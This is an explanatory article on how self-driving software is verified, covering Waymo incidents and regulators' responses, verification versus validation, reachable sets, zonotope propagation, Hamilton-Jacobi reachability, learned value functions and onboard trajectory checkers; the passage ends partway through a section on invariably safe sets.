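# How self-driving software is verified as safe, and what company labs such as Waymo contribute

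## What is being verified in a self-driving car?

In a self-driving car, software monitors the traffic, chooses a path, and steers, accelerates and brakes. Several companies now carry paying passengers in such cars with nobody at the wheel. The best known in the United States is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Verifying such a car means showing that it meets a set of requirements, mainly about not hurting people. Universities, companies and regulators each do part of this work, using mathematical proofs, simulations, track tests and records of driving on public roads.

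Machine learning makes self-driving software harder to verify than earlier car electronics. Much of the software now consists of neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train a network by running it on examples and adjusting the numbers until its outputs improve. The finished network usually works, but nobody can tell from the numbers what the car will do on a given street.

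Waymo's cars operate at Level 4 on the automation scale of SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. FAME's *Level 4* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines this as a system that performs the entire driving task and handles its own failures, with no user having to be ready to step in. The system does this only within its operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers intend it to drive in. The SAE definition of this domain, quoted in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), also includes the time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features.

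Any claim that a car is safe applies to one such domain, and the domain can change. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because the cars kept entering active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In effect, the regulator removed freeways from the domain until Waymo can show that it has fixed the problem.

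### From sensors to brakes

A collision in Santa Monica, California, is a useful example to trace through the software. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is the preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious crashes. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph near an elementary school, past a queue of five cars in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last car in the queue and went quickly between it and the large SUV in front, into the Waymo's path. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries.

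Researchers call the self-driving car being studied the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other road users. In the standard design, the ego vehicle's driving software has four stages. Companies increasingly merge some of these stages into one neural network, but the software still has to perform all four functions.

**Perception** takes raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and produces a list of objects, each with a type, position, speed and heading. A moment before the collision, a correct list would have held an SUV and no child. When a head and shoulder appeared past the SUV's bumper, perception had to add a pedestrian to the list, with a speed and heading, from a few pixels and laser points. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child at the moment the child began to emerge.

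**Prediction** uses that list, a map, and recent movement to produce likely future paths for each object. The child may keep crossing the street, freeze, or turn back.

**The planner** takes the predictions, the route and the car's own speed and position, and produces a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. In a street example from Pek, Koschi and Althoff's *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, a trajectory covers five seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. The planner replaces the trajectory as new sensor data arrives. Here the new trajectory should include hard braking.

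**The tracking controller** turns the trajectory and the car's measured motion into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. It also corrects for whatever pushes the car off that trajectory, such as a slippery patch or a slope.

All of this has to happen very fast. Waymo reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the limit Pek and colleagues use for vehicles in their examples, slowing that much takes about 0.6 seconds and a little over three metres. If any step had taken a tenth of a second longer, the car would have travelled another three quarters of a metre at 17 mph before braking.

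A requirement on the car therefore applies to the whole chain. Leahy and colleagues divide the rule that a vehicle should stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian into requirements on how the system perceives a pedestrian from sensor signals, decides what to do, and executes the decision. Engineers may be able to verify any one of these stages, but combining the results into a claim about the car is much harder, because the stages involve different things (pixels, intentions, brake pressure), and small errors that each stage's requirement permits can add up to a collision.

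### Which parts are learned, and how

Developers adopted machine learning early for perception, since nobody knows how to write rules that pick out a child from an array of pixels, and then for prediction. Tracking controllers still mostly use conventional control equations. Planners have changed most in recent years, moving from hand-written rules and cost formulas towards neural networks. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tesla went furthest, with an "end-to-end" strategy that learns to drive from camera data.

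Two training methods produce most learned planners. Imitation learning starts from recordings of human driving. Each recording pairs a situation *s* (the road, the objects, the car's own speed) with the path *a* that the human driver then took. The planner is a function π with adjustable numbers θ, and training looks for the θ that brings its paths closest to the human ones:

minimise over θ the average of ‖π_θ(s) − a‖² across all recorded pairs (s, a)

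With enough recordings, the network drives much as people do in situations like those in the data. But if it drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, it has few examples of how to recover, because careful drivers rarely drift like that. Its next output is then slightly worse, and the errors can compound. Comparing its outputs with the recordings will not expose this fault, because each recording continues along the human's path whatever the network does. The fault appears only in a closed loop, where the car's actions change what it meets next, as on a real road.

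Reinforcement learning trains the planner inside such a loop, usually a simulator. The planner drives, a scoring rule awards points *r* for progress and deducts them for collisions or harsh braking, and training moves θ towards behaviour with a higher expected total:

maximise over θ the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

Developers often start with imitation and refine the result this way. But the score only penalises collisions; it doesn't forbid them. If a metre of progress earns one point, a collision loses 1,000, and nothing else counts, the best-scoring planner will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision to gain two metres. A larger penalty reduces the risk it will accept for that gain, but not to zero.

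Learned components can also fail in ways of their own, even when nothing has broken. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) describe two of these failures in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. A network may react unpredictably to an event unlike its training data, and it may respond inconsistently to nearly identical inputs.

### Meeting the requirement, and having the right one

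Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets a stated requirement, from validation, which checks whether that requirement was the right one. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on automated testing, gives the usual mnemonic, "Are we building the system right?" for verification and "Are we building the right system?" for validation.

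The Santa Monica collision provides an example of each. Checking whether the car met the requirement to keep to the posted speed limit is verification, and anyone with a speed log and a map can do it. The car was traveling at 17 mph where the collision happened, and the limit there was 25 mph, so it passes on that stretch. A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, or roughly 1.6 seconds of driving at 17 mph, but NTSB investigators did not state the car's speed inside it.

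Whether 17 mph was a sensible speed there is a question of validation. The federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation five days later. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it will examine whether the car showed appropriate caution at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Small differences in speed matter because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at 15 mph would have stopped before the point of contact. This rough calculation takes Waymo's figures at face value, but it suggests that the choice of requirement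 mattered as much as how the car reacted. Waymo also cites its peer-reviewed model, which estimates that an attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison concerns braking and seems to take the approach speed as given, so it doesn't answer the regulator's question.

Vehicle standards require the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that the residual risk, which remains after all safety measures, is low enough to accept. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper on representing risk in automated driving, treats "acceptable", "tolerable" and "reasonable" as synonyms. It notes that a car in open traffic carries some risk even when it behaves exactly as its makers specified. A standard therefore can't reasonably require that a car never hurt anyone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes avoiding unreasonable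 risk as a principle central to the leading automotive safety methods. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which require manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). People still have to decide how much risk is reasonable, because testing the software can't determine that.

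### Why learned planners resist the older methods

Car makers have long organised safety work around the V-model, named for the shape of its diagram. They break the requirements for the whole vehicle into requirements for subsystems and then for components, which form the left arm of the V. They then work up the right arm, testing each component, each subsystem and finally the car against the matching requirement. Ullrich and colleagues argue that the V-model is reaching its limits as AI spreads through the vehicle. Applying it to a learned planner raises three main difficulties.

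In a neural network, no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as braking for a pedestrian. The behaviour is spread over a vast number of parameters that also produce every other behaviour, so a reviewer can't find the instruction, read it, and test it alone, as they could in a hand-written planner. Engineers have responded by moving some of the requirements to the training data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reviews in which each requirement on a dataset must trace back to a requirement on the AI system. For example, a team might require a minimum number of recordings of children emerging from behind vehicles. This is useful because reviewers can inspect the data, but a network can still learn the wrong behaviour from good examples.

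**The space of traffic situations is too large to test exhaustively.** Pek and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, put a number on it. They describe each surrounding road user by four variables (two for position, one each for speed and orientation) and assume ten road users, which makes 40 variables. Each lane needs three (width, curvature and the rate at which the curvature changes), so five lanes add 15. The ego vehicle needs eight: its two position coordinates, speed, orientation, rate of turning, sideways slip, tyre friction and mass. That comes to 63 variables. If each can take just 20 values, the number of distinct situations is

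(20⁴)¹⁰ × (20³)⁵ × 20⁸ = 20⁶³ ≈ 10⁸²

which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

Many of those combinations are near-duplicates, and some are impossible because they put two cars in the same place. In other respects the figure is too low, because it leaves out weather, anything hidden from view, and the type of road user, so a child and a lorry count as the same thing. There are still too many cases to check every one, but testers can learn a good deal from a well-chosen sample, as pollsters do with voters, provided that the sample includes the rare situations in which people get hurt.

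**Each software release may behave differently.** Retraining can alter every parameter at once, so an update meant to improve one behaviour may disrupt another that engineers had already tested. Pek and colleagues note that road testing would have to start again after each major software change. Yet these systems improve through frequent changes. Ullrich and colleagues describe a cycle at Tesla in which customers' cars flag the network's errors, engineers retrain it on the new data, and the company sends the next version to the fleet.

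Even a fix for one specific problem needs its own evidence that it works. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update was adequate, since most of the violations under review came after Waymo had declared it fully installed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

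### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence is the road record, the log of what a fleet has done in real traffic. It can show how often crashes happened in real conditions, but it cannot show that a car is safe before it drives, or that its software is still safe after a change. Serious crashes are also so rare that a statistically firm answer takes hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving. Leahy and colleagues point out that to collect this data, a company would have to run unverified cars on public roads for a long time.

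Engineers can test dangerous situations in simulation or on a closed track without endangering the public. In simulation, they can send a child out from behind an SUV ten thousand times, varying the gap, the child's running speed and the car's approach. Such tests can show how the software behaves only in the situations the engineers thought to include, and simulated results are only as reliable as the simulator is realistic. The new UN rules therefore set credibility criteria for virtual testing tools, according to UN News.

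A mathematical proof can cover every case within its assumptions, including cases nobody will ever simulate, but it cannot show that the assumptions hold on the road. In their examples, Pek and colleagues assume that a pedestrian accelerates at no more than 0.6 metres per second squared. At that rate, a pedestrian starting from a standstill covers at most 30 centimetres in the first second, while a child who breaks into a run covers far more. Their method also starts from the road users that perception has already detected, so it does not account for a child still hidden behind an SUV. When a road user violates an assumption, the method switches to looser assumptions for that person, but only after the sensors detect the violation.

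## What is a reachable set, and how is it computed?

To prove that a car will not hit anything over the next few seconds, engineers have to account for every way in which the car and the road users around it could move. They do this by computing reachable sets. The state of a car, written x, is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment, usually its position, heading and speed. A model of the car gives the rate at which those numbers change:

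dx/dt = f(x, u, d)

The input u stands for steering and acceleration. The disturbance d stands for whatever else affects the motion, such as wind, a slope or a slippery patch. Nobody knows the disturbance in advance, so engineers assume only that it stays within a bounded set D, and that the input stays within a set U of what the car can physically do. If the car starts somewhere in a set X₀, its reachable set at time t is

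R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀, with u(s) ∈ U and d(s) ∈ D for every s from 0 to t }

The reachable set at time t contains every state the car could be in at that time, for any allowed starting state, input u and disturbance. To check a particular plan for the ego vehicle, engineers fix u to the planned commands and let only the starting state and the disturbance vary. For another driver's car, they let u vary as well, since they don't know what the driver will do.

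A car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres between checks made every tenth of a second, so those checks could miss a collision. Verification therefore uses the union of R(t) over the whole period, often called the reachable tube.

Computers can rarely find R(t) exactly. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) point out in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* that for many types of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state. Engineers instead compute an over-approximation R̂(t), a set that is guaranteed to contain R(t) and is usually larger. F is the set of unsafe states, such as those in which two cars overlap. If R̂(t) shares no states with F, then R(t) doesn't either, so the car is safe as long as the assumptions hold.

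If R̂(t) does touch F, the states they share may all lie in the surplus part of R̂(t), where the car can never go. The check then proves nothing, and a tighter computation might still show that the car is safe. An under-approximation lies wholly inside the true set, so a collision is possible if it touches F. Missing F doesn't prove that the car is safe, because the rest of the true set may still touch F.

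### How fast the set grows

If a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s², then after t seconds it will be between 15t − 4t² and 15t + 4t² metres from where it started. The possible positions therefore span 8t² metres, which is 8 metres after one second (from 11 to 19), 32 metres after two (from 14 to 46) and 72 metres after three (from 9 to 81).

The nearest position after three seconds is closer than the nearest after two, because the formula lets the car brake to a standstill and then reverse. A car braking at 8 m/s² stops after 1.9 seconds and 14 metres. If the formula doesn't let it reverse, the three-second span shrinks to about 67 metres.

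The problem gets worse when sideways movement is included. Tyres grip about equally well in every direction, so suppose that the 8 m/s² limit applies sideways too. The possible positions then form a disc of radius 4t² around the point the car would have reached at constant speed. After two seconds the disc is 32 metres across, or about nine lanes. If an oncoming car is due to pass the ego vehicle with 1.7 metres between their sides, it could close that gap in about 0.65 seconds. On these assumptions, the ego vehicle could hardly ever prove that it was safe to meet oncoming traffic on an ordinary two-lane road. Fan, He and colleagues (2025) warn more generally, in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, that conservative sets can leave a car with no feasible path.

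Engineers can shorten the horizon, since halving it cuts the span to a quarter. They can also add assumptions. If the other car never exceeds 20 m/s, its farthest position after three seconds falls from 81 metres to 58, but the proof no longer covers a driver who goes faster. Onboard checkers, the subject of the next section, rely on both methods.

### Pushing a set forward in time

A real car turns, and its tyres slip, so no simple formula gives its reachable set. Set propagation computes the set in short time steps, much as a simulator does, but moves a whole set of states at each step instead of a single one. For this, engineers need a shape that a computer can store compactly and transform cheaply. A common choice is the zonotope:

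Z = { c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₚgₚ : each αᵢ lies between −1 and 1 }

The vector c is the centre, and the vectors g₁ to gₚ are the generators. In a plane, one generator gives a line segment, two give a parallelogram, and more give a symmetrical polygon with more sides. To apply a matrix to a zonotope, the computer multiplies the centre and each generator by the matrix. The sum of two zonotopes, written ⊕, contains every point of one added to every point of the other. The computer finds it by adding the centres and combining the two lists of generators.

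In the car example above, the state is now a pair, position and speed, starting at (0, 15). For simplicity, we assume the acceleration is constant within each one-second step. Without acceleration, a car at (p, v) moves to (p + v, v) in one second. An acceleration between −8 and 8 m/s² adds the generator (4, 8), which changes the position by up to 4 metres and the speed by up to 8 m/s in either direction.

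| Time | Centre | Generators | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (15, 15) | (4, 8) | 11 to 19 m |
| 2 s | (30, 15) | (12, 8), (4, 8) | 14 to 46 m |
| 3 s | (45, 15) | (20, 8), (12, 8), (4, 8) | 9 to 81 m |

The first entries of the last three generators add up to 36, so the position is 45 ± 36 metres, which agrees with the formula. Algorithms used in practice also enlarge each set slightly to cover accelerations that change within a step and positions between steps.

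The list of generators grows at every step and slows the computation, so algorithms occasionally replace the zonotope with a simpler one that contains it. A box around the three-second set, for example, would include a car 81 metres down the road and reversing at 9 m/s, which is impossible. Later steps carry such extra states forward. As Althoff and colleagues note, shorter time steps then no longer guarantee a tighter result, a problem known as the wrapping effect.

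All this relies on linear equations, and a car's equations are not linear. Its speed along the road, for example, is v cos θ, where θ is its heading relative to the road. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*, deal with this in a cycle:

1. Replace f with its tangent (its best linear approximation) at a point in the current set.
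2. Bound the error, by finding the largest difference between f and the tangent anywhere the car could be during the step.
3. Treat that error as an extra disturbance and propagate the zonotope with the linear model. In symbols, S_next = e^(Aτ)S ⊕ E, where τ is the length of the step, the matrix A holds the slopes of the tangent, and E covers the inputs, the disturbances and the error.
4. Repeat from the new set, with a new tangent.

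The second step keeps the guarantee, and it is also the reason large sets cause trouble. At 15 m/s, if the heading is within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of straight ahead, the tangent to v cos θ is wrong by at most ½ × 15 × 0.1² = 0.075 m/s. If the heading is uncertain by 0.4 radians, the bound is 1.2 m/s, sixteen times as much. A large set produces a large error, which makes the next set larger still. The method limits this growth by splitting a set that has become too big and propagating the pieces separately, which takes more computation.

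### Working backwards from a collision

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the equation it uses, works backward from a collision to find the states from which even the ego vehicle's best reaction is not guaranteed to avoid it.

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, set this up as a game between two players. Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the unsafe set, so that it is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside. The ego vehicle's control u is chosen to keep the lowest distance along the drive as high as possible, and the disturbance d to push it as low as possible. The disturbance can include another driver's steering and braking. With τ seconds to go, the outcome of best play on both sides is the value function:

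V(τ, x) = max over u, min over d, of the lowest g(x(s)) for s from 0 to τ

If V is positive, the ego vehicle has a response to every allowed disturbance that keeps it out of the unsafe set for τ seconds. If V is zero or negative, some allowed disturbance can force the vehicle into that set within τ seconds, whatever the vehicle does. The rules let the disturbance respond instantly to each control, so the guarantee covers the worst case.

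Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at v m/s towards a stationary lorry p metres ahead and can brake at 8 m/s². Its best response is to brake fully, which stops it in v²/16 metres. Over a horizon long enough for it to stop, V = p − v²/16. At 15 m/s, a 20-metre gap is safe (V = 5.9), but a 10-metre gap is not (V = −4.1). If a slope or wet surface can reduce braking by up to 3 m/s², the worst case gives V = p − v²/10, and the 20-metre gap is no longer safe (V = −2.5).

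For most systems nobody can write V down like this, so a computer builds it up from τ = 0, where V is simply g. For each short extra time Δ, it computes

V(τ + Δ, x) = min { g(x), max over u, min over d, of V(τ, x + f(x, u, d)Δ) }

The value at x is thus the lower of two numbers, the present distance and the best value the ego vehicle can secure from where it will be a moment later. As Δ shrinks towards zero, this rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, here in the form used by Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*:

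max { ∂V/∂τ − H, V − g } = 0, where H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

∇V lists the slopes of V with respect to each state variable. H, the Hamiltonian, is the rate at which the value changes along the drive under best play. In the lorry example on a level road, V has slope 1 in the gap and −v/8 in the speed. The gap shrinks at v and the speed falls at 8 m/s², so H = −v + (v/8) × 8 = 0, which means that a car that brakes perfectly loses no safety margin. The control that attains the maximum in H is also the best emergency manoeuvre, so the computation produces a controller along with the safe set.

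The standard solver stores V at each point of a grid over the state variables. With 100 points per variable, each added variable multiplies the size of the grid by 100. The two-variable lorry example needs 10⁴ points, and a six-variable problem needs 10¹², which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. The 63 variables that Pek and colleagues counted for a busy street would need 10¹²⁶ points.

*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long this computation took for model racing cars. Solving a three-variable model took over 38 hours on a powerful workstation, and a six-variable model took over 115 hours, even on a coarser grid. The six-variable solution was a 2.4-gigabyte file, which at four bytes per number can hold at most about 29 grid points per variable. That grid was too coarse, and a simulated car using the solution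 crashed before finishing three laps.

### Cheaper methods that keep the guarantee

Decomposition can reduce the computation by splitting the variables into groups and solving a smaller problem for each. Two three-variable grids need two million points in total, compared with a trillion for one six-variable grid. Bansal and colleagues describe a technique that gives exact answers even when the groups share some variables, and its developers applied it to models of quadrotor drones with six and ten variables. The technique works only if the equations have the right structure. Where they don't, engineers can treat a variable that links two groups as a disturbance and assume it takes its worst value at every moment. The guarantee still holds because the calculation covers the real behaviour, but more states count as unsafe.

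Proving that the ego vehicle is safe with each nearby car separately doesn't by itself prove that it is safe with all of them, because the safest move with respect to one car may steer it into another. Bansal and colleagues report that researchers extended a pairwise proof to three vehicles by adding logic that coordinates the manoeuvres for each pair.

Interval methods go further and store only a lower and an upper bound for each variable, so a six-variable set takes twelve numbers. A state can leave this box only through one of its faces, so the upper bound on speed, for instance, has to rise only as fast as the greatest rate at which speed is increasing on the face where speed is at its upper bound. According to Gould and colleagues, computing the boxes takes about twice as much computation as simulating a single trajectory. The guarantee still holds, but the set is looser because a box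 ignores relations between variables, such as the fact that a car that has gone farther has usually gone faster.

Gould and colleagues used interval sets in a planner that generates many candidate sequences of steering and throttle commands. The planner computes the boxes for each candidate, discards any candidate whose boxes leave the track, and picks the best of the rest. In simulation, they compared it with a planner that checked only one predicted path per candidate and ignored disturbances. Each planner attempted three laps 540 times, from 30 starting states, with nine settings of its priorities and two types of disturbance.

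The planner with reachable sets crashed 26 times and the simpler planner 141 times. In 25 of the 26 crashes, the car had started so close to the edge that the planner never found a safe command, and there probably wasn't one. The reported reduction in crashes, over 99%, excludes those starts. Including them, the reduction is 82%. The simpler planner was also a weak baseline. It completed only 44 runs, compared with 504 for the planner with reachable sets, and all 44 were in one of the nine settings. In most of the other settings, it got stuck instead of crashing.

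In a more informative comparison, on the three-variable model, neither the interval planner nor one based on the Hamilton-Jacobi method collided. The interval planner averaged 0.98 m/s and the Hamilton-Jacobi planner 1.04 m/s, but the interval planner did not need the 38 hours of preparation. Gould and colleagues also ran their planner on a physical 1/28-scale car, which drove more than 35 consecutive laps without a collision. The planner checked 1,024 candidates nearly 60 times a second on a desktop graphics processor, while external cameras measured the car's state very precisely.

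The guarantee covers only the planning horizon, which was 0.6 seconds on the real car, while a full-size car at 15 m/s needs 1.9 seconds to stop. A command can be safe within that horizon and still lead to a state from which a crash is unavoidable, and the authors suspect that this caused the one remaining crash. To save time, their software also checks only the corners of each position box against the edge of the track, and the proof does not cover this shortcut. The tests also included no other traffic on the track.

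### Learning the set with a neural network

*DeepReach* (2020) replaced the grid with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. Training samples states and times, measures how far the estimate is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at each, and adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch. This avoids the exponential growth of the grid, but the mismatch never reaches zero everywhere. An estimate that is too low may make the car brake unnecessarily, while one that is too high can make a state from which a collision is unavoidable appear safe. Givens and colleagues point out that DeepReach penalises both errors equally.

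Their own method, ConDR, aims to learn a value function slightly below the true one. It relies on the fact that any function V that satisfies ∂V/∂τ − H ≤ 0 and V ≤ g everywhere, and equals g at τ = 0, lies at or below the true value function. ConDR builds the two conditions involving g into the formula for the network's output. For the remaining condition, training penalises the network wherever ∂V/∂τ − H rises above −ε, where ε is a small safety margin. A further penalty keeps the network from classifying every state as unsafe, which would satisfy the conditions but be useless.

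Givens and colleagues proved that the exact solution of this modified problem is below the true value by at most ετ. They tested ConDR on four systems, ranging from a two-aircraft problem with three variables to a quadrotor with 13. ConDR wrongly classified fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach or a newer variant did, and it had the fewest collisions in simulation.

However, the proof covers the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates. If engineers knew that ∂V/∂τ − H never exceeded some number δ, they could restore the over-approximation by treating every state with V ≤ δT as unsafe, where T is the horizon. But they can test only a finite number of states, so both their estimate of δ and the resulting guarantee are probabilistic. The lack of a certain bound now looks like a bigger obstacle than the number of variables, since *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability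 for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions.

A DeepReach-style network also learns only one problem, so it needs retraining if an obstacle changes shape. *HJRNO* (Li and Chen, 2025) addresses this with neural operators, which are networks that turn one function into another. Its networks take the distance function g for a given obstacle and return the matching value function. For a two-vehicle pursuit problem, Li and Chen trained two designs on 100 pairs of random vehicle shapes and tested them on 50 new pairs. The better design had an average error of 2.8%. In a test with a single obstacle, a prediction took 0.003 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for the conventional solver.

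Li and Chen's training examples came from a grid solver, so the method can only learn problems small enough for that solver. Its training also penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so the output is not an over-approximation.

Fan and colleagues at Tsinghua University trained an operator to predict reachable sets one step at a time. It takes the ranges of six state variables and two controls and predicts the ranges of the state variables one step later. They trained it on a million examples from NNV, a conventional reachability tool. The operator took about 0.1 seconds per step, compared with 10 seconds for NNV. For a single car, the predicted set covered 98.6% of NNV's set of positions after one step but only 95.1% after five, because errors in each step carry over to the next.

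The operator's verdict of safe or unsafe matched NNV's in all 100 single-car runs and all 100 two-car runs. However, 100 runs without a disagreement are still compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3%. The predicted set also misses 5% of the positions, so it is not an over-approximation, and a collision could lie in the part it leaves out. Fan and colleagues accept that the operator may sometimes give a wrong verdict.

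### When the model itself is uncertain

Every method so far assumes that engineers know f. In practice, tyres wear, loads change, and nobody has a precise model of someone else's car. Engineers can instead compute the reachable set from recorded motion, keeping every model consistent with the recordings. Take a system with one variable, x_next = θx + w, where θ is unknown and the noise w is at most 0.1 either way. If x went from 2 to 1.7, θ must lie between 0.8 and 0.9. If x later went from 4 to 3.3, that range narrows to between 0.8 and 0.85. If x then starts between 1 and 1.2, its next value must lie between 0.7 and 1.12.

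This guarantee is as strong as one from a known model if the noise limit is correct and the equation has the assumed form. A single recording whose noise exceeds the limit can exclude the true θ and invalidate all later results.

*Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to systems with several variables. The difficult step is multiplying a set of possible models by a set of possible states. The product is not a zonotope, so earlier methods had to enclose it in a larger set that was. Zhang and colleagues use a more flexible family of shapes that represents the product exactly. On a two-variable example with 140 recorded data points, their sets were much tighter than those from an earlier interval-based method, but took 2.0 seconds to compute instead of 0.004. Their other example has only five variables, so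 the method is still far from handling a car in traffic.

Statistical methods need fewer assumptions but give weaker guarantees. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) learns the Hamiltonian from data, which is enough because the dynamics f enter the Hamilton-Jacobi equation only through the Hamiltonian. The resulting safe set is correct only with a certain probability.

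In *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, Das and Ornik (2026) give up enclosure to gain speed. They model a small vehicle whose equations are uncertain by 10 to 18%. They pick the one model that lets the vehicle get nearly as far as possible towards the ego vehicle, and compute the set for that model alone rather than enclosing the motion under every possible model. This took 0.154 seconds, while computing the full set took 0.457 seconds in CORA, a standard toolbox for set propagation. In a simulation with two other vehicles and a new plan every 0.4 seconds, only the faster method was fast enough.

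In the directions they report, the shortcut fell short of the full set by at most 4.8%, or about 9 centimetres at this scale. This error is small, but it is on the dangerous side. In directions the planner did not query, the set can be much too small, so the other vehicle may end up outside it.

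## How can a car check each planned movement before carrying it out?

Nobody can check every traffic situation in advance, but a car faces only one at a time, so online verification checks the current one while the car drives. An onboard checker, separate from the planner, computes reachable sets for that situation and accepts or rejects each planned trajectory before the car acts on it.

Althoff and Dolan tested this kind of check in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), using a Cadillac SRX that Carnegie Mellon University had converted for automated driving. On a former steelworks site in Pittsburgh, the car swung out at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) to pass an obstacle and returned to its lane. It did this 14 times over potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface. The obstacle and two other cars existed only in the software, so a fault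 could not cause a real collision with them.

A car never follows its plan exactly, so the checker also computed a reachable set for the self-driving car, allowing for position errors of up to 6 centimetres and for rough ground. A fixed safety margin, though simpler, would have to be more than a metre wide to cover hard swerves, and the car could then never drive through a narrow gap between parked cars. For the other cars, the checker computed every position they could reach while staying in their lane and driving at most 20% over the speed limit.

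Althoff and Dolan considered three situations. When the second car in the oncoming lane started at least 110 metres away, the sets never overlapped and the ego vehicle could pass the obstacle. When that car started 85 to 95 metres away, the sets overlapped, so the checker rejected the new plan and the ego vehicle kept to its previous one, which ended in a stop behind the obstacle. In the third situation, the other car left its lane after 5.9 seconds. The checker then allowed for that car crossing the lane markings, and the ego vehicle planned to brake to a standstill before the other car could reach it.

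The check took 4.2 seconds for a manoeuvre of 7.5 seconds. The car travelled about 31 metres during the check, so each new plan had to branch off from the old one at the point where the car would be when the check finished. A 4.2-second check is fast enough for passing a parked lorry, but Althoff and Dolan estimate that if a child steps into the street, the check has to finish within about 0.1 seconds.

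### The Munich method, step by step

By 2020, Pek and Althoff had cut the computation to less than 0.04 seconds (*Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*). Their checker sits between the planner and the tracking controller. It needs only the planned trajectory and the list of detected objects, so it works the same way whether the planner is a neural network or hand-written code. Pek and colleagues say their prototypes are only a few thousand lines long, short enough for a company to prove the code correct with existing tools. The company could then change the planner as often as it liked without certifying the planner.

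Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 m/s, a stationary car blocks the lane 60 metres ahead, and a faulty planner produces a plan to continue at the same speed.

**Predicting other road users.** For each road user, the checker computes an occupancy set, which is all the ground that road user could occupy at a given time. As the last section showed, this set soon fills the road if it includes every physically possible movement. The Munich group therefore starts with only lawful movements. A car may not reverse along its lane, accelerate beyond a set top speed, or move into a lane for the opposite direction. The last rule allows the ego vehicle to drive past oncoming traffic on a two-lane road.

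The number of road users at a busy junction can range from a few to more than 100, and the car's computer has to check its planned movement against all of them in time. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff use three models to calculate the set of positions each road user could reach. The simplest assumes only a top speed, so the set is a disc whose radius grows at that speed. The second also limits acceleration, and the third assumes the road user follows a lane. Each set contains every position the road user could really reach, so the area where the sets overlap does too. The checker starts with the disc and computes a more precise set only if the disc overlaps the car's planned path. If time runs out, the result is more cautious than necessary but still safe.

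**Finding how long the plan stays safe.** It isn't enough that the plan avoids a collision for the next few seconds. A car doing 10 m/s five metres behind a stationary lorry has not hit anything yet, but it is about to. Pek and Althoff therefore define the invariably safe set S(t), which contains the states from which the car can stay out of collisions indefinitely:

S(t) = { x ∈ C(t) : some control law keeps the car in C(t′) for every later time t′ }

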